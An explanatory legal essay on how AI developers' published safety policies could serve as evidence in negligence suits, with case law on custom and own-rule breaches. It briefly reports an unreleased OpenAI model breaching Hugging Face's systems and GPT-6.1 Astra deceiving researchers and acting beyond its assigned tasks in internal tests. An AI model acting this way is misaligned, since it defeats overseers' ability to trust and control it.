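# AI companies' own safety policies as evidence in liability lawsuits

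## What AI safety policies promise and how a lawsuit can use them

A frontier safety policy, or frontier framework, is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and limit severe risks. The developer names abilities it would consider dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add when a model is close to having them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that had published such a policy before the 2026 revisions. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

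When a model contributes to harm and the victim sues, the victim can compare what the developer promised in its safety policy with what it did, and the developer can offer the policy as a sign of care. Most of these suits would fall under tort law, which lets people claim money for injuries that others wrongly caused them. In the United States, judges have made most of that law, and it differs from state to state. Little of it concerns AI directly. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found "little if any" case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. Lawyers therefore argue largely from older decisions about other products and trades.

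### The documents

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as the latest. The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April.

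These policies are about disasters, which matters to anyone who wants to cite them after a smaller accident. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policies also differ in the topics they cover. OpenAI tracks its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, while Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and AI systems that might commit sabotage while people rely on them for important work. Anthropic addresses cyberattacks in a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its compliance framework for a California statute, SB 53, and other legal requirements.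 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). A plaintiff's lawyer therefore first has to work out which of a company's documents covers the kind of harm that occurred.

A behaviour specification is a developer's published account of how it wants its model to behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values, knowledge and behaviour it wants Claude models to have. These documents describe the product, whereas a frontier safety policy mostly describes what the company's staff will do. If a model helps with something its specification tells it to refuse, that is relevant to whether the product was sound, even if every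 employee followed every procedure.

Companies also keep internal standards, published or unpublished, for their own staff or products. These typically include release checklists, test protocols and security rules. A plaintiff usually obtains the unpublished ones in discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents, except privileged material such as legal advice. The published policies help show what to request. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Anthropic promises to investigate staff reports of possible non-compliance and document what it finds. A plaintiff can request these records and, if any are missing, ask why.

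Executives also make promises outside formal policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, listed voluntary steps the company had taken towards rules he would like legislators to adopt. He wrote that "we hope to formalize" these steps over time. Until Anthropic does so, the essay is the record of the promise.

### Commitments, goals and discretion

In a dispute over a broken promise, lawyers look first at the verb, and "will" signals a commitment. Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". A Risk Report is a public account of the dangers its models pose. Readers can easily check whether Anthropic has published the reports on schedule, but few of the important sentences in safety policies are this clear.

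In its safety policy, Anthropic commits to a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Both conditions depend on the company's own findings. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the board, the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges it to be. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and it can also request a review itself. In other cases Anthropic "will work toward a practice of seeking" such review. The company can therefore comply with its policy and still release a model that no outsider has reviewed.

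A commitment worded with "will" can also give the company a choice. When Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, it commits to either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If it drops a safeguard and reports the change, it has complied. To show a broken promise, a plaintiff would have to show that Anthropic made a change and didn't report it.

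OpenAI's central commitment is that it "won't deploy" models that reach its danger thresholds until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, and its leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. A plaintiff could use these conditions, because whether OpenAI publicly acknowledged a change is a matter of fact, and this exception would not cover lowering safeguards without doing so.

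Companies keep more discretion over outside testing. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model's dangerous abilities, but only "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the web page that introduces its policy, mentions involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Google DeepMind (2025) describes a risk assessment that includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which the company makes itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticizes its reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

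Goals are weaker than commitments, and drafters are careful to label them as goals. Anthropic describes the contents of its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One of them, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match everyone in its public bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting it, and finished in October 2026. If Anthropic had missed the goal, that failure alone would have given a plaintiff little to use. But Anthropic does commit to reporting whether it meets its goals, so staying silent about a miss would have broken a promise.

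Google DeepMind describes its safety protocols differently in its framework document and on its web page. In the document, the protocols aim "to address severe risks", which states a goal. On the web page, they "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable, thoroughly tested". A customer or juror is more likely to have seen the web page.

Safety policies also contain forecasts. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote of the highest danger level, called Critical, that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI said that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached that level for cybersecurity, while the update was still in progress. Failing to meet an expectation does not break a promise. But the framework also includes an instruction to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level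 until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many related research workloads paused. Lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether this amounts to a halt.

The date of the text matters as much as the verb, because a court will look to the version in force when the company acted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company loosened that commitment in its February 2026 rewrite, and it issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July of that year.

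None of this wording binds a court deciding a negligence claim. A company cannot lower the level of care the law expects by calling its precautions voluntary, and writing "will" does not automatically raise it. The wording does affect how much a jury can infer when a company departs from its policy. If the company skips a step it had flatly promised, jurors may reasonably ask why it made the promise. That question has much less force if the company had said it would take the step when feasible.

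### An invented case

Suppose a developer promises in its published policy two weeks of misuse testing and an outside review before each release. It releases a model after four days of testing and no review, and an internal memo records the choice. A user then disables a hospital's systems with the model's help, causing $50 million in losses. The skipped steps would have cost $2 million. Most of the developer's rivals promise less.

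The promise of outside review in this example is firmer than the real ones, which use words like "feasible" and "appropriate" that the parties could argue over. The example also assumes that the policy covers ordinary cybercrime. A loss of $50 million is thousands of times too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, and a real defendant would raise this point early and repeatedly.

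### What the hospital must prove

The hospital's most natural claim is negligence, for which it must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. On the disputed facts, it must show that its account is more likely true than not.

To establish duty, the hospital must show that the developer owed it reasonable care. The two had no contract, but none is required. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. The criminal's involvement complicates the claim, because modern courts tend to let a third party's misuse cut off liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it hard for them to argue that it was unforeseeable. A policy that provides for misuse testing is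 such a warning. Even so, foreseeable misuse does not always lead to liability. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for easily foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer, and states could divide over AI in the same way.

Breach means falling below the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable company in the circumstances. One way to think about it comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). On Hand's account a precaution is due if its burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

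B < P × L

In the example, B is $2 million and L is $50 million, so B equals P times L when P is 0.04. Since no test removes a risk entirely, P should stand for how much the missing steps would have reduced the chance of the loss. The steps were worth their cost if they would have reduced it by more than 4 percentage points. Counting losses to other possible victims lowers that threshold, while the developer would want to raise it by including the cost of a later release in B. Judges rarely give jurors this formula. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done, and experts and lawyers present the arithmetic in testimony and closing arguments.

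Causation may be the hospital's hardest problem, and the broken promise helps least with it. The hospital has to show that the attack would probably have failed, or never happened, if the developer had done the work. That depends on whether ten more days of testing or an outside reviewer would have found the weakness this user exploited, whether the developer would have fixed it before release, and whether the user could have done the same damage with a competitor's model. Rivals' lower promises are therefore relevant in a second way, because a user whom one model refuses may find a less guarded one. Even tracing the attack to a particular model can be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank credentials are stolen may never learn that AI was involved. The hospital must also satisfy the court that the link between the carelessness and the loss is close enough to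 make liability fair, which again depends on the user's crime and what the developer could foresee.

Proving damage may be hard even with a $50 million loss, because many states don't award negligence damages for financial loss without injury to people or property. The hospital would stress ruined equipment, corrupted data and any harm to patients, and the developer would reply that most of the sum was lost revenue. In many states, the jury can also assign part of the fault to the hospital for poor security.

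In an American trial, the judge decides whether the duty exists, which evidence the jury may see, and whether that evidence is strong enough for a reasonable jury to find for the hospital. If it is, the jury decides whether the developer was careless, whether the carelessness caused the loss, and how much the developer owes. In England, a judge sitting alone almost always decides the entire negligence claim. Few American juries would decide such a case, because most viable tort claims settle before judgment. The effect of a policy or memo therefore often shows only in the settlement amount, which reflects how both sides expect a jury would react to the document.

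### What a piece of evidence can do

Evidence is admissible if the judge allows the jury to consider it. Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, sets a low bar for relevance. An item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence, for instance under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A judge can also admit a document for only one purpose. In the hospital case, the judge might tell the jury that it may use the memo to decide what the developer knew, but not how much testing reasonable care required.

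Once the evidence is admitted, the jury decides how persuasive it is. Jurors can give the two-week promise great weight, or accept the developer's explanation that two weeks was a cautious figure and that four days of automated testing checked the same things. Both parties could use Anthropic's description of its policy as "reflecting what we believe best practices should be." A plaintiff would present it as the company's own view of how to do the job properly. The defence would answer that the law requires reasonable care, and that best practice is by definition a higher standard.

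When evidence on a point is conclusive, the jury may not find otherwise. For example, if the developer admits in its formal answer to the complaint that it tested for four days, the jury must accept that fact. Breaking a safety statute can similarly settle the whole question of breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat a violation as "powerful or even conclusive" evidence of negligence, if the legislature meant the statute to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm. They rank failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as weaker evidence, though still "strongly probative". A company's own policy, with no statute behind it, is almost never conclusive, so the parties will realistically dispute whether the jury sees it and what the jury should conclude from it.

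If the developer responds to the attack by extending its testing to three weeks, Rule 407 bars the hospital from using that change to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage safety improvements. The hospital could still use the change for another purpose, such as showing that longer testing was feasible if the developer denies it. Rule 407 does not protect the policy that was in force before the attack.

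### Why a company's own words count against it

Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when the opposing party offers them. A company has little reason to object that it could not cross-examine itself, and it can call a witness to explain what it meant.

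A company speaks through people, so the rule covers statements by people it authorised to speak and statements employees make, while employed there, about matters within their job. The memo would normally qualify if a member of the release team wrote it. State rules vary. Under California's Evidence Code, the company must have authorised the writer to make statements on its behalf about the subject, so in a California state court the developer could raise an objection to a junior tester's memo that would not apply to one by the head of the release team. The published promise of two weeks hardly needs the rule, because the hospital offers it to show that the developer made the promise, which the words themselves prove.

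The rule lets the hospital put the developer's policy before the jury with little trouble, but the developer cannot use the same rule to offer its own policy as proof that it tests as the policy describes. To prove that, the developer needs a witness who knows what happened, or test records that qualify under another exception. A developer that wants to use its policy in its defense therefore has to open its actual practice to cross-examination.

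Lawyers call a party's statement an admission even if the party confesses nothing in it, and the party may still contradict it. Anthropic published an example in October 2024, in an entry on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). The entry lists a few instances in which the company "fell short of meeting the full letter" of its policy. For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run certain tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In the same entry, Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A plaintiff could offer the list as evidence. Anthropic could then invoke Rule 106, which lets a party require the rest of a statement when fairness calls for it, so that the jury also hears the risk assessment.

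A safety policy can enter a case like the hospital's in these main ways:

- The developer cites its rivals' weaker promises to argue that it did at least what is customary in the trade.
- The hospital cites the broken promise as evidence of what reasonable care required.
- The hospital argues that by making the promise the developer took on a duty it would not otherwise have had.
- Either side uses the policy or a behaviour specification to argue over whether the model was a defective product.
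- The hospital uses the policy and the memo to show what the developer knew, and asks for punitive damages.
- Customers, investors or a regulator sue over the promise itself, as a misleading public statement.
- A plaintiff or a regulator relies on a statute that gives the policy legal force.
- Shareholders sue the directors for ignoring signs that the company was not following its policy.

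## Whether following industry custom shows reasonable care

The developer in the hospital case wants to tell the jury that it tested its model as carefully as its competitors test theirs. This is an argument from industry custom, meaning what companies in a trade generally do, as distinct from what they write. American judges usually let defendants offer custom to show care and plaintiffs offer it to show carelessness. In an ordinary negligence case, though, the evidence isn't conclusive for either side. Jurors may decide that the whole trade was careless, or that the defendant had a good reason to do things differently.

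### Tugboats and shower doors

The best-known statement of the rule is in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, but a gale rose the next day and the last barge in each line sank. Four other tows had already taken shelter, and those of their masters who testified had received that morning's forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the Montrose and the Hooper heard neither forecast because the only radios on board were their own private sets, which didn't work. The master of the Montrose testified that he would certainly have turned in for shelter if he had received a report like the evening one.

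Tug owners did not generally supply radios, and the court had to decide whether that custom was a complete defense. Judge Learned Hand wrote that it was not, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A radio cost little, was reasonably reliable, and gave great protection to barges that could not easily escape bad weather. The court held the tugs liable, but the barge owner recovered only half of its own loss because its barges were also unfit for the voyage.

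Lawyers cite the case to show that even a universal practice can be negligent, but the court did not have to decide that. Hand found "no custom at all" about radios, because one company supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. When some in a trade have thought a device necessary, he wrote, "at least we may say that they were right, and the others too slack". For AI, this remark may be more useful than the famous one. If the hospital could show that one or two developers test for two weeks before release, it could argue that they were right without calling the entire industry reckless. The developer would reply that Hand was dealing with a cheap device of obvious value, and that nobody has shown that a second week of misuse testing is also cheap and obviously valuable.

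Fifty years after the defendant in *The T.J. Hooper* tried to defend itself by citing custom, a plaintiff used custom to prove fault. Vincent Trimarco was badly cut in 1976 when the glass bathtub door in his rented New York apartment shattered. The door was ordinary glass, which looked the same as safety glass. Trimarco's expert testified that shatterproof material had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s. The landlords' own managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords installing shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury put the damages at $400,000 and took off 40% for Trimarco's own carelessness. An intermediate court then dismissed the case, reasoning that the landlords had no duty to replace the door unless someone had warned them of the danger.

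In *Trimarco v. Klein*, Judge Fuchsberg (1982) wrote for New York's highest court that the evidence of custom, together with the rest of Trimarco's proof, was enough for a jury to find negligence. A custom need not be universal, as long as it is fairly well defined and belongs to the same line of business, so that the defendant knew or should have known of it. But jurors must also find the custom reasonable. Fuchsberg quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, which said that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done". Holmes had added that what ought to be done depends on reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually do it.

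Fuchsberg also explained why custom is persuasive. It reflects the experience and judgment of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn the safe way. These reasons help in judging how much weight a particular custom deserves. A practice that companies adopted last year, and have had little time to test against accidents, reflects much less experience than the two-decade practice of fitting safety glass.

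Trimarco lost his verdict, however, because the trial judge had let the jury hear about a New York statute that required safety glass in bathrooms. The statute covered only doors installed after July 1973, and his was older. The court ordered a new trial on liability, but noted that doors landlords had installed after the statute took effect could still count towards a developing custom.

The court also approved the trial judge's instruction that one other landlord's safer practice does not by itself "establish a standard". A single careful competitor does not make a custom, but its conduct shows that the precaution was possible, and a jury can consider that in deciding what was reasonable. This distinction between custom and feasibility helps reconcile the instruction with Hand's seemingly contrary remark about the one tug company that was right.

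Most American courts follow some version of the rule that industry custom is evidence of what reasonable care requires but does not settle the question. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rule in its Restatements, which summarise judge-made law and are often adopted by courts. Under section 295A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, customs are "factors to be taken into account" but do not control where a reasonable person would not follow them. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third), complying with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and departing from it is evidence of negligence if the departure increases the risk. In either case, the jury may still reach the opposite conclusion.

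The condition about increased risk could help an AI developer with unusual methods. Suppose most developers had people spend ten days probing a model for misuse, and one developer replaced this with four days of automated testing that found just as many problems. This departure from custom would not count as evidence of negligence under section 13, because it would not make anyone less safe. Both Restatement rules concern industry custom, so they do not determine what follows when a company breaks a stricter rule of its own.

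### How often compliance settles a case

These are old cases about simple objects. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined how courts treat modern technical standards in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, which covers 107 decisions involving everything from published engineering standards to companies' internal policies. They concluded that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. For example, a federal court in Michigan treated both industry standards and a power company's internal standards as evidence about its care, but not as binding. A Washington appeals court rejected the idea that the applicable regulations set the standard of care. The exceptions they found mostly depend on positive law, such as a Michigan statute that protected makers of federally approved drugs.

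Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the parties were arguing about evidence. Judges spent much of their effort deciding whether a standard would help the jury or mislead it, and whether an expert had applied it properly. The developer in the hospital case should expect the same. To show that four days of testing is normal, it will probably need an expert who can explain what other developers do, how the expert knows, and why those developers are a fair comparison.

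Hurwitz and Lu's survey has limits. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then read the results to select decisions that discussed standards in substance. They describe the collection as incomplete and too small for econometric analysis, and they do not report what share of defendants won. It also includes many rulings on what evidence to admit, which reveal little about how juries later weighed it. Compliance with a standard could be quite persuasive to jurors even if courts almost never treat it as conclusive as a matter of law.

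How they wrote the article is another reason for care. They gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it write a first draft of the two parts that present the survey and apply it to AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft. They disclose all this, including a prompt in which they told ChatGPT that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. Some errors remain, such as a footnote in an earlier part of the article that attributes the quoted phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, although Hand's opinion does not contain it. Anyone relying on a particular case from the survey should therefore read the opinion first. The main finding is more reliable because *The T.J. Hooper*, *Trimarco* and both Restatements all support it.

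### Whether AI developers should count as professionals

Medical malpractice is the main exception. Traditionally, and still in many states, doctors meet the standard of care if they do what competent members of their profession ordinarily do, so custom comes close to settling the question of breach. A patient who sues usually needs a medical expert to testify that the doctor fell short of ordinary practice. English law is similar, and in one way more generous to defendants. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's conduct, even if other doctors disagree. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), however, a judge can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis.

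American courts have occasionally found standard medical practice inadequate too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a simple glaucoma test, although standard practice did not call for routine testing of people under 40.

An AI developer would benefit greatly if courts treated it like a doctor. If competent developers normally tested for four days, that fact would be nearly a complete defence instead of one piece of evidence. The main argument for this treatment is that jurors lack the expertise to judge how a large AI model should be tested, and after a disaster almost any extra test will look like an obvious precaution. Hurwitz and Lu describe a comparable problem with representatives of medical device companies, who sometimes advise surgeons in the operating theatre. The representatives have no medical licence,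 so it is hard to justify holding them to the professional standard. But they are there because they know the device better than the surgeon does, so it is awkward to hold them to a less demanding standard.

I find it difficult to see a court accepting the argument for AI developers at present.

Hurwitz and Lu point out that the professional standard used in malpractice cases most often applies to self-regulating professions, and that the computer scientists and engineers who build AI do not belong to one. Doctors, by contrast, need a licence, which a professional body can take away if they practise badly. A court that deferred to the customs of AI developers would be trusting companies that compete to release models quickly and have no licensing body overseeing them. The field is also so new that there is little accumulated experience to defer to. A court can take expertise seriously without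 the professional standard, because ordinary negligence law already expects people with special knowledge to use it, and experts can explain technical matters to the jury.

Treating AI developers as professionals would also carry a risk for them. Industry custom would nearly settle whether a developer breached its duty of care, so a developer that did less than its peers would very likely lose on breach. The companies with the weakest testing would therefore have good reason to prefer the ordinary negligence rule.

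### Whether frontier developers have a custom

Someone has to prove that a custom exists before a jury can weigh it. The companies' published safety policies are the obvious place to start. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul and include a promise to publish a safety framework. According to a December 2025 copy of METR's index of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty had not yet kept that promise. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

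METR also compared what the twelve published policies contain:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability measures | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
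| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Eleven of the twelve also listed cyberattacks or malware among the dangers they covered. The hospital could use all this to argue that responsible developers recognise the danger of criminal hacking, test for it, and add safeguards before release. It would find it much harder to prove that developers customarily test for two weeks or submit to outside review. The entry for accountability, for example, covers intentions about internal and external oversight, so a company can be among the twelve without letting an outsider examine each model.

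The policies also differ in approach. METR notes that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular areas of use. The policies also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. The landlords in *Trimarco* had nearly two decades to notice that their trade was switching to safety glass, but an AI developer could reasonably argue that its industry's custom changes too quickly for it to know which version to follow.

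Custom depends on what companies do, which can differ from what they write. Even a sincere company can fall short of its policy, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of evaluations late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more useful here because one of its categories grades the tests that companies have carried out. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

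These grades are opinions, and a court would want evidence of the underlying tests. But if they are even roughly right, whether a custom exists depends on which companies count. The developer in the hospital case might look fairly careful compared with all nine companies, but its four days of testing and lack of outside review might look poor compared with the leading three. Both Restatements refer to the customs of others in like circumstances, so the hospital would argue that the developer should be compared only with companies that have similarly powerful models. Each side would then need evidence of what those companies do, and might demand test records from the developer's rivals, who would resist handing them over.

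The Future of Life Institute also concluded that reassuring talk from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The hospital therefore cannot prove that the industry's custom is demanding just by citing ambitious policies, and the developer cannot prove that it is lax by showing that most of its rivals promise less, since some of them may do more than they promise.

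In September 2026, OpenAI gave a rare public view of industry practice when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

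So at least one developer had a standard that stopped a commercially important release. One company's decision is not a custom, but a plaintiff suing another developer could use it to show that holding back a model after bad test results is feasible, as Hand used the tug company that supplied radios. OpenAI could cite it in its own defence as evidence that test results affect what it releases. The decision would be less helpful to the hospital, because the hospital's complaint is about a criminal misusing a model, while the reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were about the model's own conduct.

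Legislation may eventually make industry practice more uniform. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs through June 2026, found that the state AI bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror industry practice. If these laws lead companies to follow those practices more consistently, *Trimarco* suggests that their conduct can count towards a custom, even in a case where the statute does not apply.

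If matching industry custom were a complete defence, companies could lower the legal standard by weakening their safety policies together. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Under Hand's rule, however, a court can still find that the whole industry is doing too little.

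### What the missing steps were worth

If custom does not settle the matter, the jury still has to decide whether two weeks of testing and an outside review were worth the trouble. Hand's formula gives the parties a way to argue about it. Suppose the hospital's expert persuades the jury that the missing steps would have cut the chance of the $50 million loss by 10 percentage points, say from 15% to 5%:

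0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

The developer could have avoided $5 million of expected harm for $2 million, so by this measure it was careless to skip the steps. Now suppose the developer's expert is more convincing, and the steps would have cut the chance by only 2 points, from 15% to 13%:

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

The steps would then have cost twice as much as the harm they prevented, so the developer would win under the formula. The hospital could still win if it showed that the same weakness endangered other people. At 2 points, the steps become worthwhile once the total loss at stake exceeds $100 million, and adding the losses of little more than one other hospital of the same size would be enough to reach that.

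The hospital could also break the $2 million into parts. Suppose the ten extra days of testing would have cost $500,000 and cut the chance of the loss by 1.5 percentage points, while the outside review would have cost $1.5 million and cut it by another half point. Together they would have cost more than the expected harm they would have prevented. But the testing alone would have prevented $750,000 of expected harm for $500,000, so the developer should have done the testing. A plaintiff does not have to defend every precaution the defendant skipped, and will usually do better by choosing the cheapest one that might have worked.

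Nobody will know the true reduction in risk, but the developer's records may help in estimating it. If testers on earlier models found most of the serious weaknesses in the first four days, 2 points is plausible. If they kept finding them in the second week, the hospital's figure is more plausible. An expert might also run the skipped tests on the released model to see whether they reveal the weakness the attacker used.

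A rival's decision to stop after four days doesn't change any of these sums. It is at most indirect evidence about the numbers. If several developers had tried a second week and dropped it because it found almost nothing, that would support the lower estimate. But they might have stopped early because they were racing to release and because most of the harm from an attack falls on someone else. Unlike the barge owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, who had hired the tugs and could have asked for radios, the hospital had no contract with the developer and no say in how long it tested. For its rivals' habits to help it much, the developer would have to show that they stop at four days for reasons related to safety.

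## Whether breaking one's own rule shows negligence

The hospital also has evidence that does not depend on what rivals do: the developer broke its own promise about testing and outside review. Breaking one's own safety rule looks careless, but American courts differ over how far a jury may act on that impression. They differ less than it seems, because lawyers often treat three questions as one:

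- May the jury see the rule?
- May the jury treat a breach of the rule as evidence of negligence?
- Can the rule, without other evidence, prove what reasonable care required?

In several of the best-known decisions, courts let the jury see the defendant's own rule but held that the plaintiff needed other evidence to win.

### Whether the jury may see the rule

On a rainy afternoon in January 1962, Los Angeles police officer Abraham Weber was driving to a suspected bank robbery with his siren on when he collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Dillenbeck died two days later. Witnesses testified that Dillenbeck had a green light. Several put Weber's speed at 40 to 60 miles an hour, while Weber said it was 30. The police department had told officers in its training bulletins to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. The trial judge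 kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment and gave two reasons why the jury should have seen the bulletins. First, an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment that a precaution is practicable and will not unduly hamper the work, and jurors need such help to apply a standard as vague as "due care". Second, an employee who breaks a safety rule may be careless simply because he ignored an instruction, whatever the rule contains. For this reason, the court thought that breaking an employer's rule was even more persuasive evidence of negligence than departing from custom.

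The city argued that the bulletins were only guidance. Two dissenting judges agreed, describing them as cartoon-illustrated lessons that were not intended as orders. The majority instead asked whether a text showed specifically how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. It noted that a California court had already admitted a railway rule requiring a crewman at the rear of a train "when practicable". A developer therefore could not keep its policy from a California jury just because the policy contains words like "feasible".

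The court noted, however, that a rule that merely restates the general duty of care would be inadmissible, because the jury would learn nothing new from it. OpenAI could raise this objection to its vague promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The objection would not apply to the developer's promise in the hospital case, because two weeks is a specific commitment.

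An Illinois appeals court reached the opposite result in a case involving a lifeguard memo. Eric Jones drowned in 2007 at a public beach run by the city of Springfield. State regulations required one lifeguard for every 100 bathers, which the city's property manager considered "too lax". He had written to the beach managers that a guard must be on duty in every area swimmers were using. On the day Jones died, one guard was watching both the diving area and the area next to it. The jury set damages at $750,000 and reduced them to $525,000 for Jones's share of the fault.

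In *Yarborough v. The City of Springfield* (2016), the Appellate Court of Illinois ordered a new trial because the jury should not have seen a memo setting out the city's internal policy. The city had met the state's minimum, and the court held that a stricter internal policy did not show a breach of duty. The decision has limited reach because it is not precedent, the plaintiff alleged wilful and wanton conduct, which is worse than negligence, and the court acknowledged that Illinois judges have admitted hospitals' own bylaws as evidence.

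The two courts also drew different conclusions from ignorance of a rule. None of the Springfield lifeguards testified to having seen the memo, and the Illinois court counted this against using the memo to show wilful misconduct. The Supreme Court of California thought that if Weber did not know his department's rules, his ignorance might itself be evidence of negligence. A developer whose release team had never read its safety policy would be better off under the Illinois approach.

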